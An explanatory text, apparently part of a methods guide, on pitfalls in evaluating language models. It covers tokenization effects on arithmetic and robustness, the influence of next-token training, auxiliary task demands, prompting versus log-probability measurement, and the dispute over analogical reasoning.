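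Studies should report the whole distribution of a model's answers, because an average of 3 could mean that the model always answered 3 or that it answered 1 half the time and 5 the other half. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared models' answers with those of people in several countries. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and always chose the most probable token, the average squared difference between its answers and Americans' was 0.188, far larger than the 0.069 between Germans' and Iranians'. When its answers were sampled at random instead, the difference was 0.022, which is typical of two Western countries.

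The distribution should include refusals and unclear replies, which accounted for most of GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to pull the lever. It should also include exact repeats of each prompt, collected in the same session as the variations. Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the original trolley prompt on two days in March 2026, nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14% even though the model version was the same. If Himmelreich had used a different wording on the second day, the drop would have looked like an effect of wording.

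## How do exact tokens and next-token training affect the result?

Besides visible changes in wording, two stimuli can differ in ways that are easy to miss, because a language model receives tokens instead of letters and was trained far more on some strings than on others.

### How a tokenizer cuts words and numbers

Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding. Developers begin with a vocabulary of single characters and a large collection of text. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, such as "t" and "h", adds "th" to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split into several.

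The pieces that a word is split into often make little sense to a person. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, give examples from a Mistral model. "Hollywood" is one token, but "hollywood" is three ("hol", "ly" and "wood"), and "genders" splits into "g" and "enders". They also gave the small model Phi-3.5-mini a sentence about ostriches putting their heads into the sand. The model judged that the sentence implied "Ostriches hide their heads in the sand" but not "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand". For this model, "hide" is one token and "bury" is two.

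The two verbs also differ in meaning, so the example doesn't show that the extra token caused the mistake. Pawar and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers from four models on seven tasks. In 17 of the 28 combinations, wrong answers were associated with significantly worse tokenization. But the measure they used also depends on the probability the model assigned to the pieces, so it mixes two possible causes. With a plain count of split words, the association was significant in 12 combinations. The researchers call tokenization a weak cause of errors and claim only a correlation.

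Numbers show the problem more clearly. Meta's first two Llama models split every number into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of three, according to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Here is the sum 100100100 + 999999 under each scheme:

| Tokenizer | First number | Second number | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single digits | 1·0·0·1·0·0·1·0·0 | 9·9·9·9·9·9 | 1·0·1·1·0·0·0·9·9 |
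| Groups of three | 100·100·100 | 999·999 | 101·100·099 |

A person sees one sum, but the first model works in single digits, reading 15 number tokens and writing nine, each chosen from ten possibilities. The second works in groups of three digits, reading five number tokens and writing three, each chosen from about a thousand possibilities. Both write from left to right, although carrying works from right to left. The last groups of three digits add up to 1,099, which carries 1 into the middle. With that carry, the middle groups add up to 1,100, which carries 1 into the first. The second model has to allow for this carry in its first token, 101, while the first model can write "1" and "0" before the carry matters.

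### When the groups don't line up

Both numbers in that sum have a length divisible by three, so the groups come out the same whichever end the tokenizer starts from. Most numbers don't. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer grouped digits from the left. One of their examples was 8302080 + 3529456:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
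| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the left | 830·208·0 | 352·945·6 | 118·315·36 |
| From the right | 8·302·080 | 3·529·456 | 11·831·536 |

In the top row, 830 stands for 8,300,000 but 118 stands for 11,800,000, so the digit groups in the question don't line up with those in the answer. Singh and Strouse forced the second grouping by adding commas. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9% when the prompt included eight worked examples.

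Singh and Strouse tested whether commas helped because people usually write large numbers that way or because the commas gave the model extra tokens to compute with. Writing 8#302#080 worked about as well as using commas, so familiarity wasn't the reason. Putting separators every three digits from the left, which added just as many tokens, didn't help.

GPT-3.5's errors were also strangely regular. When the answer was longer than both numbers, it got only 8.25% of the sums right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Yet when the worked examples showed it how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the problem already had them. A researcher who had used only numbers without commas would have badly underestimated its arithmetic.

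These models are from 2023. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Models from 2025, such as GPT-5, still misalign the digits in some additions, perhaps partly because of tokenization.

Tokens also determine what a model has to produce at each step of its training. To separate reading from writing, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some read single digits and some read whole numbers, and each kind wrote its answers in one form or the other. This is the accuracy of the best versions:

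| | Writes digits | Writes whole numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens matter most, because the networks that wrote digits learned faster and more reliably. The table supports this less clearly, since accuracy fell sharply only when both input and output used whole-number tokens. Better evidence comes from inside the networks. Just before the answer, simple classifiers could read only its first digit from the networks that wrote digits, but all three digits from those that wrote whole numbers. Two models can therefore give the same answer after computing quite different amounts of it in advance. In a related experiment from *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a network learning six-digit addition came to represent properties such as evenness when its tokenizer split numbers into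 three-digit groups, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

Researchers rarely account for how models split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how the models split numbers, and 69% compared models that split them differently without mentioning it. Some of the differences those papers attribute to numerical ability may come from the tokenizers.

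### Tokenization invariance

The same text can usually be cut in many ways. A tokenizer might always turn "cat" into one token, but its vocabulary also contains "c" and "at". A model has *tokenization invariance* if it behaves the same however the text is cut. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write this as:

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂)

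Here t₁ and t₂ are any two sequences of tokens that spell the same string, and f is the model's output. An experimenter can test this on an open model by feeding it the unusual tokens directly. The text looks the same on the screen either way, so there is no equivalent test for people.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran such a test on three instruction-tuned models with 20 English benchmarks. They cut the prompts either at random, into finer pieces than usual, or into single characters. The table gives the share of normal performance that each model kept:

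| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The first two did surprisingly well, given that the models had been trained on only one way of cutting each text. But some losses were larger than the averages. On the Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, random cuts lowered Qwen's accuracy from 72.4% to 55.6%.

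Splitting text into tokens in unusual ways sometimes improved accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right, Llama's accuracy in addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. This is cleaner evidence than the experiment with commas, because only the tokens changed, not the text. Splitting code into single characters raised Llama's accuracy at describing what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%.

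Base models did much worse than instruction-tuned models. When asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model treat the unusual token splits as misspellings, but that a base model continues in the same style while an instruction-tuned model tries to give a fluent reply. They tested models at successive stages of training and found that most of the robustness appeared in the first stage of instruction tuning.

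Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages with six tasks. With random cuts, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal accuracy, compared with 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B and 11.4% for Qwen3 8B. Llama's loss was about twice what Zheng and colleagues had found for the same model in English, but the two studies used different benchmarks and chose cuts differently.

In a better comparison, the unusual cuts produced almost as many tokens as the normal ones, so longer prompts couldn't explain the losses. Accuracy on school science questions barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%), but it fell in Arabic (78.3% to 73.0%) and Hungarian (78.9% to 71.1%). If a model's personality scores differ on a Hungarian translation of a questionnaire, researchers therefore need to rule out the tokenizer as well as the translation as the cause.

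The test can also make a model look more robust than it is. Qwen's accuracy in Gujarati fell only from 54.3% to 52.6%, but its tokenizer already cuts Gujarati almost letter by letter, so there were few other ways to cut the text.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

These studies changed how text was split into tokens for models that had already been trained on one way of splitting it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of using different tokenizers from the start of training. It compared 14 base models of about a billion parameters each, all trained with the same architecture, mixture of text and number of tokens. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies also had the same starting values.

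The researchers chose easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", and altered them as real users might, with typing errors, missing accents or decorative lettering. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. The average drop ranged from 0.17 for the tokenizer TokenMonster to 0.27 for Tekken. TokenMonster has a small, English-only vocabulary, but tends to split a word the same way wherever it appears. Making the model larger while keeping the same tokenizer helped only slightly. The drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion.

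Decorative letters caused an average drop of 0.53. The drop was only 0.11 for the model with the XGLM tokenizer, which converts decorative letters to plain ones first, so that model received nearly the same input as it would with plain text.

The 14 tokenizers differ in several ways, so the study can't show which feature is responsible. The general part of the benchmark has only 40 original questions, translated into five languages. Because some tokenizers pack more text into each token, training on equal numbers of tokens gave one model about 100 gigabytes of text and another 471. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness.

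The three studies conflict less than their titles suggest. TokSuite changed the text itself and tested base models, which Zheng and colleagues had found to be fragile. An instruction-tuned model can cope well with an unusual tokenization of "capital" and still have trouble with the misspelling "captial". Random tokenization is also a much harsher test than an ordinary experiment, where the text is always tokenized in the normal way. Tokenization is therefore probably a minor source of error when an instruction-tuned model answers an English questionnaire. It is much more suspect when the task involves numbers, spelling, invented words or a language that the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

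### Training to predict likely text

One string may be much harder for a model than another with the same number of tokens. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should start from the problem a language model was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is. They expected this even for tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher.

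The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how well a possible answer fits the input, and the second is how probable that answer is as text in general. In a cipher only one answer fits, so if a model's decoding were perfect, every other answer would have a first factor of zero. If its decoding is slightly uncertain, several answers will have a first factor above zero. Suppose the correct sentence fits the coded message ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common in English. The wrong sentence is then ten times more probable as the answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble this calculation, not that models carry it out.

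One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, including "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then had another language model replace some words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

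The choice of cipher mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three could surely decode a shift of two.

GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of single-token words, so splitting words into tokens wasn't the obstacle. Its sorting accuracy also varied with how common each order is in web text. Alphabetical order is about 150 times more common than reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting but 32% on reverse. It sorted numbers equally well in ascending and descending order, which web pages mention about equally often.

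Frequency doesn't fully explain how well GPT-4 handles shift ciphers. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from the text they examined. They claim only that improbable cases are harder for a model, not that they are impossible.

### What remains of the effect

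McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tasks to the September 2024 preview version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

The effect of rare tasks on accuracy mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". Rare tasks also took more reasoning. When forming acronyms, o1 got 100% right using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second task. Psychologists similarly compare reaction times when everyone gets the answer right.

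*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and other models also did better at such ciphers with English words than with nonsense words. GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first, second and third letters only when the text was English and the shift was three, which suggests it had memorised how common words look in Caesar's cipher.

A recent test of grammar found a much smaller effect. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) gave seven base models pairs of sentences such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and checked which sentence had the higher log probability. They wrote 67,000 pairs with common words and another 67,000 with words that occur less than once per six million words. The rare words made the sentences much less probable, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

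The design helps to explain the difference, because both sentences in a pair contain much the same rare words and most of their effect cancels out. In the cipher task, the model has to write the improbable text itself. The larger losses came where grammar depends on knowing a particular word. For example, the reader of "a bhikkhuni edifies herself" needs to know that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun. People who didn't know the word would have trouble too, so these losses are weak evidence about how a model handles grammar.

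Probability still matters, but how much depends on the task. Current reasoning models may well decode these short ciphers almost perfectly. If so, accuracy alone would not show the effect of probability, and an experimenter would need to use harder items or count reasoning tokens.

### Matching stimuli for a model

Psychologists who compare two lists of words often match them on length and frequency. For a language model, the equivalent is to match them on tokens and probability.

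Suppose a researcher tests whether a model reasons worse about unfamiliar objects by giving it one story that mentions a lamp and a chair, and another that mentions a "blicket" and a "dax". If the model does worse on the second story, the reason may be that the objects are unfamiliar, that their names take more tokens, or that the text is improbable. The researcher can check for differences in tokens before the experiment by running both stories through the tokenizer. They should tokenize the whole prompt, because many tokenizers use different tokens for "hello" at the start of a line and after a space.

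A third story could use rare but real objects whose names take as many tokens as the invented ones. If the model does well on that story and badly only on the one with blickets, token count doesn't explain the failure.

Researchers can use log probabilities to check whether the texts are equally probable. If one version of a sentence has a natural log probability of −42 and the other −55, the first is about 440,000 times more probable under the model. For a closed model, the researcher can use an open model's probabilities as an estimate. Matching the probabilities of the correct answers matters most, because McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the answer had a stronger effect than the probability of the input. In their acronym task, both conditions had the same answers, such as RESPOND, and only the words leading to them differed.

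Sometimes two tasks can't be matched on both inputs and answers. McCoy and colleagues also compared the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit with a similar but meaningless one. The two formulas give different answers for the same input, so they ran the experiment once with equal inputs and once with equal answers. GPT-4 got 33% and 44% right with the familiar formula, and 0% right with the meaningless one both times.

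Matching can also remove the effect being studied. In a study of how models respond to surprising events, making the surprising story as probable as the ordinary one would remove the surprise. The researcher could instead vary word rarity separately from the surprising event, as White and Arase did, and check whether the response to the event stays the same.

When a task needs arbitrary symbols, researchers should test several sets, because an effect that appears with only one set is probably due to those symbols. A researcher who calls two boxes A and B, for example, should also run the experiment with the names swapped and with several other pairs of names, and report the results for each. The same applies to puzzles that use numbers to stand for colours.

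The last check is to repeat the study on a model with a different tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share one, so agreement between them can't rule out a tokenizer effect. The researcher must match the stimuli again, because words with equal numbers of tokens in one model may have unequal numbers in another. If the result holds, it is less likely to be a tokenizer effect. If it doesn't, the cause could be the tokenizer or other differences in the models' training. With an open model, the researcher can then split the original text into different tokens and see whether the result changes.

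## When does a failure show that an ability is missing?

A language model can fail a test of an ability it has, because the task may also require things that aren't part of that ability. These extra requirements are called auxiliary demands. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that failure always means the ability is missing. Voudouris and colleagues gave the example of dogs that failed a test of object permanence because the container distracted them.

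When a person fails a test, psychologists routinely distinguish competence from performance, since the person may have the ability but be unable to show it on that test. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers rarely consider what else might have caused a model to fail, though they look hard for tricks that could explain its successes.

An auxiliary demand differs from ordinary difficulty because it requires an ability other than the one being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, illustrate this with arithmetic. Larger numbers make a sum harder, but the test still measures arithmetic. Turning the sum into a word problem adds reading, so a child who can add might still fail.

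### Two ways to test grammar

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model knows English grammar. One of their examples was the *minimal pair* "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. Millière and Rathkopf credit this example to Hu and Frank.

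The obvious method is to show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better English. The other is to ask nothing and compare the log probabilities of the two sentences. If each word is one token, the difference is:

log P(Every child has studied) − log P(Every child have studied) = [log P(has | Every child) − log P(have | Every child)] + [log P(studied | Every child has) − log P(studied | Every child have)]

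The shared words "Every child" cancel out, much as the rare words did in White and Arase's pairs. The model passes if the difference is positive.

To answer which of two numbered sentences is grammatical, a model has to understand the request, keep track of which sentence is number 1 and reply with a number. Suppose two models always give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. One follows the request every time, while the other follows it 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. If you ask them, the first will score 100% and the second 60% (20% plus half of the remaining 80%), although their grammatical ability is the same.

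Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Measuring log probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking the models questions. Asking about both sentences together worked better than asking about each separately, at least for models that did better than chance.

Hu and Frank then tested whether model size matters, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They called the difference in results between a less demanding method and a more demanding one the *demand gap*. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, both for grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, so a demanding test can exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. They also followed word prediction through the training of one model, OLMo 7B, and detected the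 ability earlier with log probabilities than with questions.

In the Pythia and OLMo families, however, the gap for grammar hardly changed with size, because even the larger models did no better than chance when asked.

The result has since reversed in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 minimal pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when measured by log probability, and those with 70 billion or more did better when asked. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that some much smaller recent models also did better when asked, though on an unusual kind of sentence.

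| Study | Models | Parameters | Which method did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and Levy | 6 | 80 million to 3 billion (Flan-T5 only) | Log probabilities, nearly always |
| Hu and Frank | 13 | 1 to 70 billion | Log probabilities, usually by less in larger models |
| Song and colleagues | 21 | 1.5 to 405 billion | Log probabilities below 70 billion, questions from 70 billion |
| Pasternak | 17 | 0.6 to 35 billion | Log probabilities in small models, questions in some with 12 billion or more |

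Scoring may explain part of the change. Suppose a model favours the answer "1". When the grammatical sentence comes first, the model gives "1" a probability of 95% and "2" 5%. When it comes second, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The model picks "1" both times, so Hu and Frank would score it as right half the time. Song and colleagues combined the two orders before deciding whether the model was right, as did Pasternak. The right answers then have a joint probability of 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and the wrong ones 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so the model passes. This scoring removes the effect of the preference for "1", which is an auxiliary demand.

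### When log probabilities are the wrong measure

Pasternak's sentences show how log probabilities can understate a model's ability. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" puts the stress in the right place, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" doesn't. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress with capitals, bold, italics or underlining. All 17 models did better than chance by log probability, but Gemma 4 31B did much better when asked to choose between the replies, getting 95.3% right with the better of two prompt wordings.

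Pasternak suggests that models seldom add this kind of emphasis without a reason. If so, the log probability of a stressed sentence reflects the model's tendency to avoid emphasis as well as its knowledge of where the stress belongs. When the experimenter asks the model a question instead, the stressed sentences are already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to produce them.

If that's right, even stranger ways of marking emphasis should lower accuracy more when it is measured by log probabilities than by forced choice. Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of punctuation on either side of the stressed word. Accuracy did fall more by log probabilities, even after allowing for the different starting points. Forced choice had been significantly more accurate in five combinations of model and wording, and that number rose to 12 with the punctuation.

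Comparing log probabilities has its own auxiliary demand, because it works best on text the model might plausibly write. It can also fail when the model lacks context. In a small test with Chinese minimal pairs, Hu and Levy found that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.6 by log probability and 0.8 when asked to choose. They suggest that the Chinese wording of the question may have helped a model that OpenAI had optimised for English.

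The advantage of log probabilities may not extend beyond grammar. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of what models infer from words such as "some", found no consistent advantage for either method.

Some questions have no equivalent in log probabilities. Hu and Levy's example is which of two sentences is more plausible but less grammatical. Log probabilities also leave out whatever a reasoning model would write before answering, and researchers can't get them for many commercial models. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

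It's also unclear whether a model's answers to questions and its log probabilities measure the same knowledge. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own log probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The correlation between answers and log probabilities was never above 0.25 on the grammar pairs where models or methods disagreed, even within the same model.

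Song and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't confuse a model's answers about grammar with the knowledge it uses to produce sentences. Pasternak accepts that the two may differ, but compares them to comprehension and production in people and sees no reason to treat only production as real. The method should therefore depend on the claim. Log probabilities are better evidence of which sentences a model tends to write, but questions are a better test of whether it can correct someone else's grammar.

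### When people get training and models don't

The same test can also demand more of a model than of a person because the experimenter has prepared them differently. This happened in a dispute about sentences nested inside other sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The verb "are" has to agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man", even though "cabinets" is closer to "holds".

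In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) found that language models made almost no errors when the inner subject and verb were close together. On harder nested sentences, the models did worse than chance, and people did better than they did. Guessing can't explain a score below chance, so something must have biased the models towards the wrong verb.

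Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to give the models something similar. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than the human participants had seen. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that people, too, may need some practice before they do well on the hardest sentences.

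The examples may have taught the models how to do the task instead of just showing them what it was. Training and feedback may have done the same for the people. An experimenter could test whether the models learned from the examples by using ones that show the format without any nesting. If these simple sentences are enough to restore a model's performance, it probably hasn't just learned the nested pattern from the prompt.

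Using identical text for people and models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Volunteers know they are in an experiment and can usually tell what the researcher wants, but nothing in a bare sentence indicates to a base model that its choice of verb will be scored. Researchers should therefore give people and models equivalent help in understanding the task, and report any practice trials, feedback, tools and chances to look back at the materials. They can also test both with and without practice to measure how much it helps each.

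### How much reasoning to allow

A transformer produces each token in one pass, which allows a limited amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. If it writes out intermediate steps, it gets another pass for every token and can use what it has already worked out, much as a person uses pen and paper.

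An experimental model called Huginn-0125 can do extra computation without writing extra text, by repeating part of its internal computation before it produces a token. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it completed a sentence about someone who was making mini lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", which makes no sense. With more repetitions it favoured "glow sticks", though it had received no hints and written no reasoning in between. One example is weak evidence, but the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with more repetitions.

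The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, argued in 2023 that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because extra time and resources are of no use to it, whereas people can often correct a mistake about a complicated sentence if they think again. Hu and Levy replied that examples or written reasoning can correct a model's errors too. Reasoning models have made Katzir's argument much harder to defend. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 experiment in which letting a model use more reasoning tokens raised its scores on hard mathematics and science questions, though the extra tokens can't have changed what it had learned in training.

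More reasoning isn't always better. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss each appeared to do best on mathematical tasks with an intermediate amount of reasoning. A researcher who chooses the highest reasoning setting may therefore underestimate a model.

Researchers should vary how much a model can reason, as they vary the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model scores 20% without reasoning on a multiple-choice test with five options, which is what guessing would give. If it scores 60% with 500 tokens of reasoning and 90% with 2,000, the 20% score is weak evidence that it can't solve the problems. If it instead scores about 20% at every setting, a shortage of computation is a much less likely explanation. Researchers should also separate wrong answers from responses that the token limit cut off before the model answered.

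Comparisons with people are harder, since nobody knows how many tokens are equivalent to a minute of thought. One option is to test people and models under time pressure and again with plenty of time. A claim that people reason better than a model is weak if the people had half an hour and the model had to answer immediately.

### The dispute over letter strings

All of these problems came up in an argument about whether language models can reason by analogy. In a typical puzzle from that argument, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

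In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 these and other analogy problems. They found that GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogies.

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) suspected that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. They gave it problems with a made-up alphabet that began x y l k w b, so the letter after y was l. Some problems also skipped letters. GPT-3 did worse than it had on the original problems.

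Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Some problems also added up to three complications, such as reversing the order or repeating each letter. These are the average scores across all the alphabets, including the normal one:

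| Added complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse when the alphabet changed. (GPT-3's score with one complication leaves out the symbol problems, which people found especially hard, so that comparison flatters it.)

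In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered alphabets had added an auxiliary demand. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position to use an unfamiliar alphabet, and that language models were bad at counting. They tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually used code to find the letters' positions without being told to, and its accuracy was then not significantly different from people's. It did much worse without code.

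Webb and colleagues list the errors GPT-4 made when using code. Their counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems when letters moved one step and 30 of 60 when they moved two. Many of its wrong answers were reasonable. For instance, if the example sorts five letters by swapping the second and fourth, a solver could take the rule to be "swap the second and fourth" rather than "sort the letters". Counting such answers as correct would raise the scores to 50 and 43 out of 60. People made similar errors at a similar rate, so this doesn't put GPT-4 ahead of them, but some of its failures occurred because the problems had more than one good answer.

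The experiment doesn't show that counting was the obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning, which gave it more computation as well as a way to count. The experiment lacked a control in which GPT-4 could write out its reasoning but not use code.

Code can turn the letters q a h v into the positions 12, 13, 14 and 15. This removes the need to count, but it also replaces a strange alphabet with ordinary numbers, and Hodel and West, like Lewis and Mitchell, wanted to test how models handle the strangeness. However, GPT-4 produced this translation without help, and finding a familiar form for an unfamiliar problem is arguably part of reasoning by analogy, which counts in favour of Webb and colleagues.

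Lewis and Mitchell had also asked the models which letter came just after or before a given letter in each altered alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. The simplest puzzles need only one such step, so a model that can find the next or previous letter shouldn't have to count positions. Harder puzzles, such as those that move a letter by two places, may still require counting.

But Lewis and Mitchell's comparison wasn't equal either. People solved a practice problem and then saw the answer, while the models got no examples. The software also cut off the models' replies at the closing bracket, which left no room for reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell chose simple prompts because they were testing a claim that models could solve new problems without examples, and they left reasoning models for later work.

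Trouble with counting letters doesn't explain another of their results. In one test, the subject works out the pattern in a grid of digits to fill in a blank. GPT-4 got 81% right when the blank was in the bottom right corner, as in the original test, but 48% when it could be anywhere. People got 72% and 77% right, respectively. GPT-4 had no trouble saying where the blank was in a simple grid. Perhaps the last digit is easier for a model to fill in because it only has to continue the text, but this new explanation would need its own test.

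The published tests in this dispute go no further than the versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. The closest newer evidence is a 2026 study of transitive inference by Russin and colleagues. In that study, reasoning usually made open-weight models more accurate when the prompt reversed a familiar order, such as American states by population. Current reasoning models would probably solve the simplest altered-alphabet puzzles easily, since they can write out each letter's position. That would show that they can do the task, but it wouldn't settle why GPT-4 failed.

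### How to test an excuse

If a failure can be blamed on counting, instructions, missing examples or too little reasoning, it may seem that no result could show that a model lacks an ability, because someone defending the model can always blame another demand of the task. This is a serious objection, because "competence under ideal conditions" means nothing if the ideal conditions are whatever makes the model succeed.

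An excuse for a failure should therefore make predictions that could turn out to be false. A researcher could check three predictions of the claim that counting explains GPT-4's failures.

**If a demand of the task causes the failures, the model should also fail when that demand is tested alone.** To test counting, the researcher could ask for the position of a letter in the altered alphabet, or for the letter two places after it, without mentioning analogies. The model should also fail the counting questions and the puzzles on the same items. Suppose it places the letters correctly for 40 of 100 puzzles. If counting is the main obstacle, it should solve far more of those 40 puzzles than of the other 60. If it solves 45% of both groups, counting isn't the main obstacle.

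If a model fails because the task also requires it to count letters, removing that demand should restore success. One version of the prompt could number the letters of the alphabet so that the model doesn't have to count them. A second could allow written reasoning but no code, and a third could number the letters and allow no reasoning. People should get the numbered alphabet too, because they may also do better with it.

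The change mustn't give away the answer or make a lucky guess more likely. Hu and Frank also compared free answers with multiple-choice answers, on problems such as this: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. A model that chooses at random between those two prices will be right half the time, but it will hardly ever produce $1.50 by chance when it answers freely. Small models could therefore show a large demand gap on such a problem without any hidden ability. (The relationship between this gap and model size wasn't statistically significant.) The grammar comparison avoids this, because a random guess has a 50% chance of being right with both methods.

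**The demand should harm other tasks that share it.** If a model fails an analogy task because it can't count positions in a list, it should also fail when asked for the ninth item on a shopping list. It should do well on equally unfamiliar analogies that require no counting. If the counting problem appears only in the original task, it doesn't explain much about the failure.

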